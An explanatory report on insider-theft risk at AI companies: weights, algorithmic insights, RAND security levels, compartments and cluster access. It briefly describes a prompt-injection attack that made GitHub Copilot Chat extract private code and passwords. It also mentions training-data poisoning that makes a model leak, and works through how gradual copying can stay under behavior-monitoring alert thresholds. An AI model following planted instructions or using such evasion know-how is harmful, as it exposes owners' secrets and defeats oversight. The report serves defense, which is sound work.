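# How research habits at AI developers weaken defenses against insider theft

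## What insiders can take and where research openness comes from

An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access to an organization harms it, whether on purpose, under pressure or through carelessness. At companies that build advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, much of this risk is theft. An employee, a contractor or someone who recently left might pass a trained model, or the unpublished methods behind it, to a competitor or a foreign government. Security specialists call this unauthorized transfer exfiltration.

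AI developers find it particularly hard to guard against insider theft because of how their researchers like to work. Many came from universities and kept their field's habit of sharing notebooks, code, computing time and half-finished ideas with anyone who might use them. This sharing speeds up research, but it also leaves secrets in more places and exposes them to more people than a security team would want.

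The problem became public news in October 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cited five people familiar with the matter who recalled internal warnings about the company's security practices from before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported researchers' view that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. A month later, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AI developers were recruiting from American intelligence agencies.

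### Weights and insights

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large list of numbers, called weights, until the model does its task well. Anyone who has the file containing the weights can run the model. Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, argues for guarding the weights first. They are the product of everything expensive in a model's development, including the data, the research and above all the computing. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. It puts the cost of running a model on about 750 words of text at less than half a cent. A thief pays only the running cost. He also needs the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, but he may be able to work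 that out from the weights. He can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

The size of model weights gives them some protection. The most capable models take up terabytes, and sending one terabyte over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours. That is long enough for monitoring to detect the transfer or for a cap on outgoing data to stop it. A company also knows where its weights are stored, so it can keep them on a few guarded servers and off employees' laptops.

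The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a leading model's weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a top model, and arguably two: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both findings can be right, depending on what counts as theft, because nobody had to break in to get these models. Meta had already given LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, and Mistral had given its model to early customers. Models that a company keeps for its own use may be even more tempting to steal. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats them as high-value targets and adds that they give a malicious insider a powerful tool for doing further damage.

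An algorithmic insight is a different sort of thing. RAND's follow-up study, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, defines it as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. It may concern how to train a model, how to refine it after the main training run, or how to run it cheaply. Some insights are bulky, such as a training system that takes tens of thousands of lines of code. Others are tiny. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, rests on an operation that fits on one line:

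Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here Q, K and V are tables of numbers computed from the input text, d is the width of the first two tables, and softmax turns raw scores into proportions that add up to one. The result determines how much each word draws on every other word. Google published the transformer in 2017. If it had kept the idea secret, an engineer could have stolen it by memorizing it. Participants in the RAND study said an insight of this kind could also leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

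They name four properties that determine how exposed an insight is. The first is its size, for the reason just given. The second is how many people need it for their work. The third is where it exists, since a training recipe may exist as code, as a document and in five people's memories, and each form can be stolen in a different way. The fourth is whether outsiders can infer it from how the product behaves.

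A thief can use a stolen insight again and again, although it doesn't give him a working model. Researchers estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, which is a factor of about 2.8 a year. A rival that obtains a year's worth of such improvements can therefore do with one chip roughly what used to take three, for every model it trains afterwards. Even a list of failed experiments has value, because a competitor can avoid repeating them.

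A stolen idea is useful only to a thief or buyer with the chips, data and engineers to act on it. A criminal gang could use stolen weights fairly directly, but a training recipe would be nearly worthless to it except as something to sell. The likely customers for insights are therefore other AI developers and the states that back them. The public record is less reassuring for insights than for weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that at least two leading AI companies have lost research-related intellectual property to theft, and considers many undisclosed cases likely.

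### Who the insiders are

The category is wider than the payroll. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, covers anyone who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources or knowledge of them. That takes in contractors, vendors, repair staff and former employees. Their motives and circumstances differ a good deal:

- Some insiders act for money or a career. A former Google engineer stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including designs for custom hardware, and a court convicted him, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recounts.
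- Some have a grievance. CISA's typical case is an employee who wants to "get even" over a missed promotion or a dismissal and leaks sensitive information.
- Some cooperate with an outsider who recruits them. US authorities arrested two Navy sailors in 2023 for passing military information to China in exchange for bribes.
- Some act under coercion. Russia stands accused of making Ukrainian intelligence officers spy by threatening to kill their families.
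- Some arrive with the theft already planned. RAND's examples of such placement include Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of Israel's biological research institute, who passed weapons research to the Soviet Union.
- Some are only careless. Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of internal data in 2023, passwords and more than 30,000 chat messages among them, because an access token opened more storage than its creator intended.

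An insider can have more than one motive. According to prosecutors, the Google engineer meant to start his own AI company in China. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also records this charge. A theft can serve both private ambition and a foreign state's interest, and a company's logs would look the same whichever motive was behind it. Insiders can also be junior. The same report cites an intern who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code, and the access that allows such sabotage will often also allow theft.

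Recruitment is also easier than most people imagine. RAND explains that a foreign agency's officer can pose as a start-up founder, a journalist or a fellow academic, and can fit the story to what the employee already believes. In RAND's example, an employee thinks the company should be more transparent, and the recruiter presents the leak as a step toward transparency. This approach is promising in a profession that regards sharing as a virtue. It also means that an insider may do serious damage for a state while believing that no state is involved.

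When CISA revised its insider threat guide in September 2026, it expanded the material on hybrid and remote work, which change how much control an employer has over physical and digital access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA updates insider threat guide*.

### RAND's two studies

Much of the vocabulary for discussing security at AI companies comes from the two RAND reports. The 2024 report lists 38 attack vectors, which are distinct techniques that help someone steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribery to armed break-ins. It also sorts attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5.

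| Grade | Typical attacker | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has far less money but much more access |
| OC4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
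| OC5 | Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match these grades. A company at SL3 has defenses that would likely stop an OC3 attacker. The levels are cumulative, so it also meets the requirements of SL1 and SL2. SL5 is defined less firmly, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

RAND puts disgruntled employees in the same grade as criminal syndicates because robust protection against either takes a comparable investment. The measures only partly overlap, so SL3 includes both sets. A company can therefore reach SL2, which means doing ordinary corporate security thoroughly, and still have no defense against its own staff. RAND says insiders are among the biggest risks for a system at that level.

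OC3 is also limited to insiders with an insider's resources. If a leading intelligence service trains an officer, gets him hired and supports him for years, the operation belongs in OC4 or OC5, whatever his job title, and SL3 is not meant to stop it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept this structure in July 2026 and applied it to insights, with insight security levels ISL1 to ISL5. They list 44 attack vectors, 38 of which they count as inherited. The six new ones are elicitation (drawing secrets out of someone through seemingly innocent conversation), former employees, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks information. Five of the six involve people talking, leaving, or being seen or heard. The entry on inside surveillance mentions hidden recorders in conference rooms.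 Three months later, OpenAI disclosed that it had found one.

These lists are based on expert judgment. For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 people, including eight senior security staff at leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. The interviewees estimated how feasible each technique would be for each grade of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic defenses. Most commented on fewer than half of the techniques. They disagreed widely about espionage and physical intrusion but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

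The 2026 study was smaller, with 20 participants. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. Two weeks before the workshop, participants received worksheets for rating attacks and defenses. For each attack, they answered yes or no to whether a given grade of attacker could carry it out. The researchers pooled the answers, converted them to a scale from 1 to 5, and compared the score for attackers with the score for defenses. Where the two differed, they adjusted the security level. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and collected comments on a draft.

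Participants rated human intelligence, which covers recruiting, pressuring and charming people, as the highest-priority threat. They judged that even amateurs could use several other routes, including misconfigured systems and former employees.

A high score built from yes-or-no answers shows that the participants agreed an attack was feasible, not how often it happens or succeeds. With 20 raters and a straightforward conversion, one person's change of mind moves a score by 0.2. The make-up of the group matters more. Three participants were specialists in human intelligence attacks, four were security engineers, four were security leaders, and only one was an AI researcher. Such a group knows much more about how spies work than about what researchers lose when access to a shared folder is restricted. Opinions also varied with professional background. Most participants from intelligence backgrounds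 called advanced physical protection essential, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that it was worth the cost. The study is good evidence about which routes a competent attacker would consider, but it offers only informed opinion about how AI researchers behave, so evidence from actual incidents is also needed.

### Where the openness comes from

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1942 that scientists treat findings as common property and that a discoverer keeps only the recognition. Researchers who keep a result secret therefore get no credit for it, and someone else may publish it first. Their jobs, grants and reputations depend on papers that other people read and cite.

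Machine learning took the principle further than most fields. In 2001 some forty editors of its leading journal resigned in protest at restricted access and backed a free alternative. Researchers then came to rely on preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, because a result could be out of date by the time a journal published it. Companies also shared their software. Google released TensorFlow, its software for building models, in 2015, and Facebook later released PyTorch, so a newcomer could soon start with the same tools as a large company. By 2019 the field's largest conference was asking authors to submit code with their papers so that others could check the results quickly.

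University computing also got researchers used to reading each other's files. Graphics chips were scarce, and a department would typically buy one cluster for everybody. Students shared its machines and chips and kept their data on a common file system, where they normally got a working setup by reading a colleague's directory. Strict permissions would have slowed people down without protecting any secrets, since everything on the cluster would appear in a paper within the year.

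Companies that wanted these researchers had to accept their customs. In its founding announcement in December 2015, OpenAI promised to encourage its staff to publish papers and code. Apple, famous for secrecy, began letting its AI researchers publish a year later. Companies have since published less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, for example, it withheld the model's size, architecture and training method. But withholding research from outsiders does not by itself change what colleagues show one another, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still describe a research culture that values openness and collaboration, which makes its members receptive to a stranger's technical questions.

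The field has benefited greatly from openness. The RAND study's appendix illustrates valuable insights with public papers on the transformer, the standard optimizers that adjust weights during training, efficient methods for fine-tuning, and faster ways to compute attention. Two of the papers it lists show that openness also helps correct mistakes. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published rules for dividing a computing budget between a bigger model and more training data. They advised developers with ten times the computing to make the model about 5.5 times as large and use about 1.8 times as much data. Two years later DeepMind researchers tested this advice and found that model and data should grow in equal proportion, so by about 3.2 times each. Developers had been building models too large for their data. If OpenAI had kept its rules private, DeepMind could not have checked them, and OpenAI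 might have followed bad advice for longer.

Openness does not explain all of the field's progress, since spending on chips also grew enormously over the same years. Still, researchers have good reason to think that sharing works, because they have watched it work throughout their careers.

### Few people, few copies, recorded actions

Defenses against insiders run counter to research openness. Insiders already have badges and passwords, so a company cannot simply keep them out. It can limit what they can reach and how many places store it, and record what they do.

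Limiting people means applying need-to-know, the rule that staff see only the information their work requires, and least privilege, its technical counterpart, which gives each account only the permissions its task needs. RAND calls reducing the number of people with authorized access to weights a critical part of SL3. Some of its experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls drastically, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The paper that introduced GPT-3 in 2020 had 31 authors. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022), Ladish and Heim noted that each developer on such a project has a laptop and needs some access to the models. Not every author needed the full weights, but GPT-3 was a small project by current standards.

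Protecting the main weights file does not protect a forgotten copy. RAND treats gathering all copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls. Records deter people who fear being caught and help investigators find thieves who were careless. For the most sensitive actions, a company can also require a second person's approval, known as two-party authorization.

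Ordinary research habits undo these conditions without anyone meaning harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who works on training data at a fictional company. She reasonably wants to know how a colleague's new training recipe depends on the data that goes into it. She needs perhaps a paragraph of the recipe, but the colleague pastes all of it into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. Within minutes, the recipe has spread beyond one team, there are new copies on the messaging service and her laptop, and nobody can reconstruct who read what.

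A company can reduce the conflict between research access and security for model weights, because most people who work with a model need to run it or measure it, and few need to read the whole file. RAND therefore recommends software interfaces that let researchers use the weights but make them hard to copy, which reduces the pressure to cut the number of users.

Insights can't be separated as neatly, because a researcher has to understand a method to improve it, and once he understands it he has a copy. The best available substitute is to divide the knowledge into compartments, each with its own list of authorized people, and to pass summaries between them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this the central principle of insight security. Its mild forms are a small burden, while its strict forms would change how a laboratory operates. Even then, departing employees take some of the knowledge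 with them, and they may not realize that what they remember is secret.

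## Shared notebooks, open documents and company-wide chat

Research results spread inside a company through ordinary work. Suppose a researcher at an AI developer is testing learning-rate schedules, which vary how much each step changes the model's weights as training proceeds. She finds a schedule that gets a small model to the same quality with 10 percent less computing. She works in a computational notebook, a document that mixes code, charts and comments. It contains the method, the evidence for it, the versions that failed, and perhaps a password she forgot to remove.

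The settings and scores of her runs are also in the experiment tracker, an internal website where colleagues compare training runs to avoid repeating each other's work. She writes a design document proposing a larger test, and a dozen people comment on it. She posts the method and its main chart in a chat channel. Her manager copies both onto a slide for a meeting about the next large model. The larger test succeeds, and an engineer adds the schedule to the company's code repository with a note explaining the change.

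The method now exists in six places, each with its own readers, and a thief can choose the least protected one. If the company locks the repository, a thief can still get the method from the slide. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list other places where such details collect, including abandoned code, email attachments, and drafts of conference talks and grant applications. They note that poorly guarded extra copies of data played a part in breaches at Uber, Heathrow Airport and the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

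### What employees describe

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, published a detailed account of the company's habits soon after he left. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos* reports that nearly everything ran on Slack, a workplace chat service, and that he received about ten emails while there. *Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) quotes his description of one giant code repository, which contained both libraries by Google veterans and throwaway notebooks by new PhDs. Most improvements to models began as small experiments, and the promising ones went into a bigger training run.

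Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution* also quotes French-Owen on why people worked this way: good ideas could come from anyone, and it was often unclear in advance which would pay off. Small groups therefore started projects without asking permission, and others joined the ones that looked promising. Three or four prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, were circulating before the company decided to launch one. People could only join a project if they could find it. In a customer story published by Slack, an OpenAI research engineer said the service helped him "feel connected to anyone in the organization". Slack had a commercial reason to publish that, but it fits French-Owen's account.

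OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 employees to more than 3,000 during his year there. A document open to all employees therefore had about three times as many potential readers when he left as when he arrived, even if no one had decided to share it more widely. About 70 percent of those potential readers had joined after him.

French-Owen also says that some Slack workspaces required permission and that the company closely guarded its revenue and spending figures. Other people close to OpenAI told the Financial Times about much tighter restrictions on certain research projects in the same period. The accounts are compatible if most of the company was open and a few projects were closed. French-Owen worked on products, so his account is better evidence of the company's general habits than of what researchers on the most secret projects could read. Other developers may have different habits.

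### Why the usual controls stop working

Need-to-know depends on someone deciding who needs each document, and nobody makes that decision when every employee can read it by default. Strong passwords and encryption don't help much, because they establish only that the reader is an employee. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a fictional company at ISL1 that encrypts and logs its communications but lets any logged-in employee open any insight. An attacker who tricks one employee out of a password can read all of them.

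A rough calculation shows how much the number of readers matters. Suppose that one employee in a thousand (an invented rate) would steal for an outsider, independently of the others. The chance that a group of n readers includes at least one thief is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 95 percent for 3,000 readers and 4 percent for 40. The real benefit of a short list is probably smaller, because a foreign agency would try hardest to recruit the 40, though it would first have to find out who they are.

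Data-loss prevention software tries to detect sensitive files as they leave the company's systems. It works best on material with a recognizable form, such as credit card numbers, or on files that someone has labeled. A training method has no standard form, so if a company labels nothing, the software has little basis for distinguishing an unpublished learning-rate schedule from one in a textbook. Blocking every file that contains training code would stop the research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that researchers, too, may not recognize which technical details are secret and which are publishable.

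Behavior monitoring can miss gradual theft because the software learns what is normal for each person and flags only large departures from it. Suppose a researcher opens 60 documents on an average day, with a standard deviation of 20, and the software raises an alert at three standard deviations above the average, or 120 documents. On an average day he can copy 40 extra documents and stay well below the limit, which would give him 2,400 documents after 60 such days.

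If he normally opened 10 documents a day, with a standard deviation of 3, the alert would come at 19. He could take about 8 extra a day, or 480 over the same period. If he had no access to other projects, those documents would all come from his own. Logs are useful after a theft in either case, but investigators start with a very long list of suspects if everyone reads widely.

### The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's forum

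In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, attributes this account to two people familiar with the incident.

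OpenAI's executives told employees about the theft at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. They also informed the board, according to Jackson's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (2024). They did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not consider the theft a national security threat or inform the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the theft from the New York Times in July 2024. OpenAI then said it had found and fixed the underlying problem, according to Vumetric's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (2024).

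The hacker, an outsider, apparently didn't get past OpenAI's defenses around its models, but still obtained design details because employees had discussed them on a forum. The case is also relevant to insider theft, since an employee with a forum account could have read the same posts without breaking in. The public record doesn't establish how valuable the stolen details were or whether anyone used them.

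The intrusion prompted Leopold Aschenbrenner, a program manager at OpenAI, to write to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He said the company cited a leak but had fired him for political reasons. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure.

His account of the alleged leak shows what can go wrong when a company does not label its documents clearly. According to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, an online commentary sympathetic to him, he removed the confidential parts of a brainstorming memo and then shared it with outside researchers in Google Docs. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything a human brain can) in 2027–2028. He thought that information was already public. This is one side of a dispute,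 but a label would have recorded what the company considered secret before he shared the memo.

### Assistants that can read everything

AI assistants can undo a company's existing access restrictions. Companies connect them to code, documents and chat so that employees can ask a question instead of searching. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that an assistant with wider access than the person using it can reveal material that person isn't allowed to see. For example, an employee who cannot open a certain repository asks for help with his own code, and the assistant suggests a technique from that repository, though he may not realize where it came from.

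An AI assistant can reveal restricted files in two ways. Some assistants look up files when they receive a question, and these leaks are much easier to prevent because the company can make the assistant check the user's permissions before each lookup. Others were trained on the files, so their weights contain some of the restricted knowledge, and a permission check on files can't remove it. For these assistants, the company has to keep the material out of the training data or limit access to people who may see all of it. For ISL2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend reviewing any use of sensitive documents as training data and keeping the resulting model inside the same security boundary.

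*The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that Google has given its engineers an internal coding assistant trained on proprietary data. The article does not report a leak from the assistant, but a tool of this kind needs to be reviewed for that risk.

The best documented vulnerability that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite concerns GitHub Copilot Chat, a commercial assistant for programmers. In 2025 researchers demonstrated that an attacker could use it to extract source code and passwords from other people's private repositories. They used prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text the assistant will read so that it follows them as if they came from its user. The attack shows that anything an assistant can read may become reachable by someone without permission to read it. Because it was an attack by outsiders, it does not show how often assistants leak secrets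 between teams in the same company.

An AI assistant raises the risk of theft even if it has only its user's permissions. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that many people there connect their ChatGPT to Slack (quoted in Willison, 2026). An employee would not have time to read thousands of old conversations, but an assistant could quickly search them and collect every remark about one training method. Access that once did little harm would then become useful to a thief. If honest employees' assistants also read widely all day, a thief's searches would be harder to notice.

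Employees may also misjudge how much an assistant can access. Ma (2026), in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*, describes a Meta employee whose Muse agent reminded her, on her personal phone, to answer her sister's message on the encrypted service Signal. The reminder revealed nothing about a colleague's work, but someone who is surprised that an assistant has read her private messages may also be surprised by which work documents it can access.

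### From informal need-to-know to enforced compartments

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a different default for ISL2. Researchers would share sensitive work only with the teams that need it, and anyone who wanted wider access would have to give a reason. Managers and team leads would decide who gets access, without codewords or a formal map of the company's secrets. Document and code systems would grant access according to a person's role. The company would also forbid sending sensitive insights through personal email, text messages or chat applications it does not manage.

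This takes little effort and already keeps out most casual readers, but it depends on managers' judgment. A busy team lead can still share a whole folder because finding the right paragraph would take longer.

At ISL3, the company turns these habits into rules that its software enforces:

1. It decides which insights belong together and writes down what each compartment contains, including its documents, code and systems. One boundary might separate model designs from methods of processing training data, and another might separate research prototypes from finished products.
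2. It gives each compartment a codeword that reveals nothing about the contents. The key that matches codewords to projects is itself secret.
3. It keeps a list of the people authorized for each compartment and reviews the list regularly. They receive training and sign a confidentiality agreement that names the compartment.
4. It labels documents by sensitivity, for example "internal", "restricted" or "highly restricted". It also tags the files, so that computers can refuse to copy them into an unapproved folder or cloud service.
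5. It connects the lists to its login system. When someone leaves a project, removing one name closes the documents, code and other connected systems at the same time.
6. It records information moving between compartments. If someone repeatedly copies material from several compartments into one place, the system raises an alert.

The order matters because the later steps rely on the earlier ones. Data-loss prevention software can't detect a label until someone has applied it, and monitoring can't treat a request from another team as unusual until the company has set boundaries between teams.

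Chat remains a weak point because, even if a company restricts a channel to the people on a compartment's list, a member can still retype a method in a general channel, where it has no label. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add controls on copying text and capturing screens at ISL3, but these prevent only some of the ways to move a short idea. They regard ISL3 as similar to what security-conscious companies in defense contracting and other regulated industries already do, and they expect it to noticeably limit how people work.

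### OpenAI's tents and Meta's closed building

OpenAI has tried a strict system called "tenting", in which only employees admitted to a project could see its information. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relays Financial Times reporting based on unnamed people close to the company, describes tents that separated code, data and conversations. One tent covered o1, a model that OpenAI developed in 2024 to reason through problems before answering. Only people cleared for o1 could discuss it in shared office areas, according to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*.

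McKay dates the start of the changes to the summer of 2024. They sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI believed had copied OpenAI's models by training on their outputs. That belief may explain the urgency, but tents would not have stopped this kind of copying, because a competitor can collect a public product's answers without an employee's help.

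OpenAI's first tents made collaboration harder. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. This harms both research and security, because when a researcher needs one fact from a project, the company must either delay her work or give her access to far more than she needs. OpenAI later began giving people access to only the parts of a project they needed, which is closer to ISL3.

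By November 2026 the separation extended to the offices. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI used "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and that its private and public meeting rooms were in separate areas with different access rules. These measures are meant to keep people from seeing whiteboards or overhearing conversations, which document permissions cannot do. A recording device in a meeting room, like the one OpenAI found, gets around both the office measures and the document permissions.

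Meta's main visible barrier surrounds a whole team. Its Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park, California, that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to Constantin. The restriction is striking because The Star reported in 2024 that Meta was freely sharing its model designs. Restricting entry to the building does not limit what people inside can read about each other's projects, or protect documents that other employees can open from their own desks. Meta may restrict that access too, but the reports about the building do not establish this.

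### One training recipe in two compartments

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues retell the story of Dr. Chen, the data researcher who received a whole training recipe over chat, for each security level. At ISL2, she instead asks her manager. The manager asks the head of the training team, who sends Dr. Chen a summary of how the recipe performs with different data.

At ISL3 the recipe is in a compartment called ALPINE, and her own work is in another called SUMMIT. The owner of ALPINE authorizes a transfer, and someone cleared for ALPINE writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings. The summary is sent through a logged channel, and the monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has moved from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. A thief who took over every account in SUMMIT would get the summary but not the recipe.

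An invented example shows what Dr. Chen might lose. Suppose she reads in the summary that the recipe saves 30 percent of the computing when computer code makes up 40 percent of the data, but only 10 percent when code makes up 10 percent. From this she can decide that her team should collect more code. Now suppose the savings come from a high learning rate early in training, which works only if the earliest data is very clean. The summary omits this because it would reveal part of the method.

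Dr. Chen's team then moves the cleanest documents to the end of training for unrelated reasons. The next training run becomes unstable, and neither team can easily explain why, because Dr. Chen doesn't know about the learning rate and the training team doesn't know about the new order. With the full recipe, she might have seen the problem before the run started.

The training team loses something too, since she might have suggested a way to make the recipe work with less clean data. People on other teams may lose even more because, unlike Dr. Chen, they may not know that the recipe exists or what to ask about it. An engineer working on cheaper ways to run models might have recognized that the same method solved his problem, but he has no reason to ask about a compartment when he can't tell from its name what it contains.

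A company can recover some of this knowledge. The summary could state that the recipe needs clean data at the start, which reveals a little of the method but prevents the failure. One trusted researcher could be on both lists and check changes that affect both teams. ISL3 allows this, but ISL5 prohibits it for the most sensitive compartments.

Dr. Chen could also test her data without reading the recipe. ISL3 includes systems that assemble sensitive components only while a job runs and restrict access to them afterwards. If the company let her try the reordered data in a small run on such a system, she would see the training fail and could ask the ALPINE team for help before the large run began.

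## Broad access to clusters, code and stored credentials

Dr. Chen's test run would take place on a research cluster, a large group of servers with AI chips that many teams share. The cluster holds training code, data and model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them, so a thief with wide access to a cluster may get both the weights and those methods. Restricting documents and chat does little to stop him, because he can reach the same secrets through the machines.

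### How a research cluster works

A researcher who wants to train a model logs in to an entry server and submits a job, which is a request to run a program on, say, 512 chips for two days. A scheduler, the software that shares out the chips, queues the job and starts it when enough chips are free. The program reads its data, and often an existing checkpoint, from storage that every server in the cluster can reach. It regularly writes logs there, as well as new checkpoints so the run can resume if a chip fails.

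The storage system checks identity before it opens a file, so every job needs an identity to run under. A short test may run under the researcher's own name. Long or automatic jobs often run under a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person and keeps working after the researcher goes home or leaves the company. The program proves its identity with a credential, such as a password or a long random key, and someone has to store that credential where the program can read it.

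Some engineers also have administrator rights, which they need to repair software, stop jobs that hang and clear full disks. An administrator can normally read any file on a server and inspect the memory of any program running there. Encrypting the weights on disk doesn't stop an administrator from copying them, because a program must decrypt them into memory before using them. Confidential computing, which keeps decrypted weights inside a protected part of the hardware, could prevent this, but RAND judged in 2024 that it was not yet ready for production use with AI chips.

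A person can read the weights without being on the access list for them. They may be able to submit a job under a service account that has permission, change the code that such a job runs, or find the account's credential. Suppose the access list for a weights file contains one service account and ten administrators, and 400 researchers can submit their own jobs under that account. Then 410 people can read the weights, although the list has only 11 entries. RAND therefore treats code that can access the weights as sensitive, along with configuration files that affect security.

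### Why researchers keep wide access

Large training runs often fail, and the cause can be hard to find. A sudden jump in a model's error might come from bad data, a colleague's change to the code or a faulty chip. The engineer on duty has to check all of them, possibly at night. If the run uses 10,000 chips at an assumed $2 an hour each, every hour she waits for permission costs $20,000. The company can avoid the wait by giving everyone on the duty roster standing access, which is permission that stays in force even when no one is using it.

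Researchers also reuse each other's runs. A researcher can start from a colleague's partly trained checkpoint instead of repeating the training, and needs the colleague's exact code and settings to compare their methods fairly. Other researchers study what happens inside a model and may need to read many of the weights directly. According to RAND, popular software for this research and for debugging gives its users full access to the weights. A company that wants to narrow researchers' access may have to replace the software first.

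Managers also grant broad access to meet deadlines. In the week before a release, a manager may give six people access to a whole project because working out which files each of them needs would take too long. Nobody has an urgent reason to remove the access later, and removing it might break a job that someone is running. A researcher who changes projects every six months and never loses a permission will have access to six projects after three years, though she works on only one.

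### How many people can read the weights

RAND's 2024 report recommends limits on access but doesn't count the people who had it. In an interview that August, Sella Nevo, who led the study, estimated that hundreds of people had access even at the developers that took security most seriously (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). He thought this was far too many, but acknowledged that model developers, infrastructure engineers and interpretability researchers (those who study models' inner workings) needed the access to do their jobs as things stood.

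He named no company, and no developer seems to have published a count since. The number may have risen as companies hired more researchers, or fallen as they tightened security. A published security level gives only a rough idea. AI Frontiers noted in 2025 that Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with SL2, but SL2 allows a model's full development team to have access.

At SL3, RAND limits how many people may have each kind of access to the weights. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts how much output comes back, up to 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and only 20 may copy them. RAND (2024) listed reducing access among its urgent priorities. It thought developers could achieve most of these priorities within about a year but had not yet fully carried them out.

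### The chance of at least one leak

The calculation for readers of a company-wide document applies to weights as well. If N people can take the weights, and each independently does so in a given year with probability p, the yearly chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With an illustrative p of 0.0001, or one person in 10,000 each year, 50 people give a yearly risk of 0.5 percent and 2,000 people give 18 percent. The result depends heavily on p:

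| Yearly probability per person (p) | 50 people | 300 people | 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 2% |
| 0.0001 | 0.5% | 3% | 18% |
| 0.001 | 5% | 26% | 86% |

If each of N people with access has a probability p of stealing in a given year, the yearly risk of theft is close to N times p as long as that risk is small, so halving the number of people roughly halves it. The risk also builds up over time. If p is 0.0001, the risk from 50 people is about 5 percent over ten years.

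Nevo made a similar calculation with a much higher p. He argued that no chief executive has 50 employees she is at least 98 percent confident would not steal the weights. Even if she did, the chance that all 50 were honest would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent, leaving an almost two-thirds chance of a leak.

His figure describes how well a manager can know her staff, and he gave no time period for it. It would be implausibly high as a yearly rate, because a developer with 300 such people would then expect six thefts a year. That is hard to reconcile with the absence of any confirmed theft of a leading model's weights, even if some thefts remain secret. His example is a good argument against relying on personal trust, but it is poor evidence of how often employees steal.

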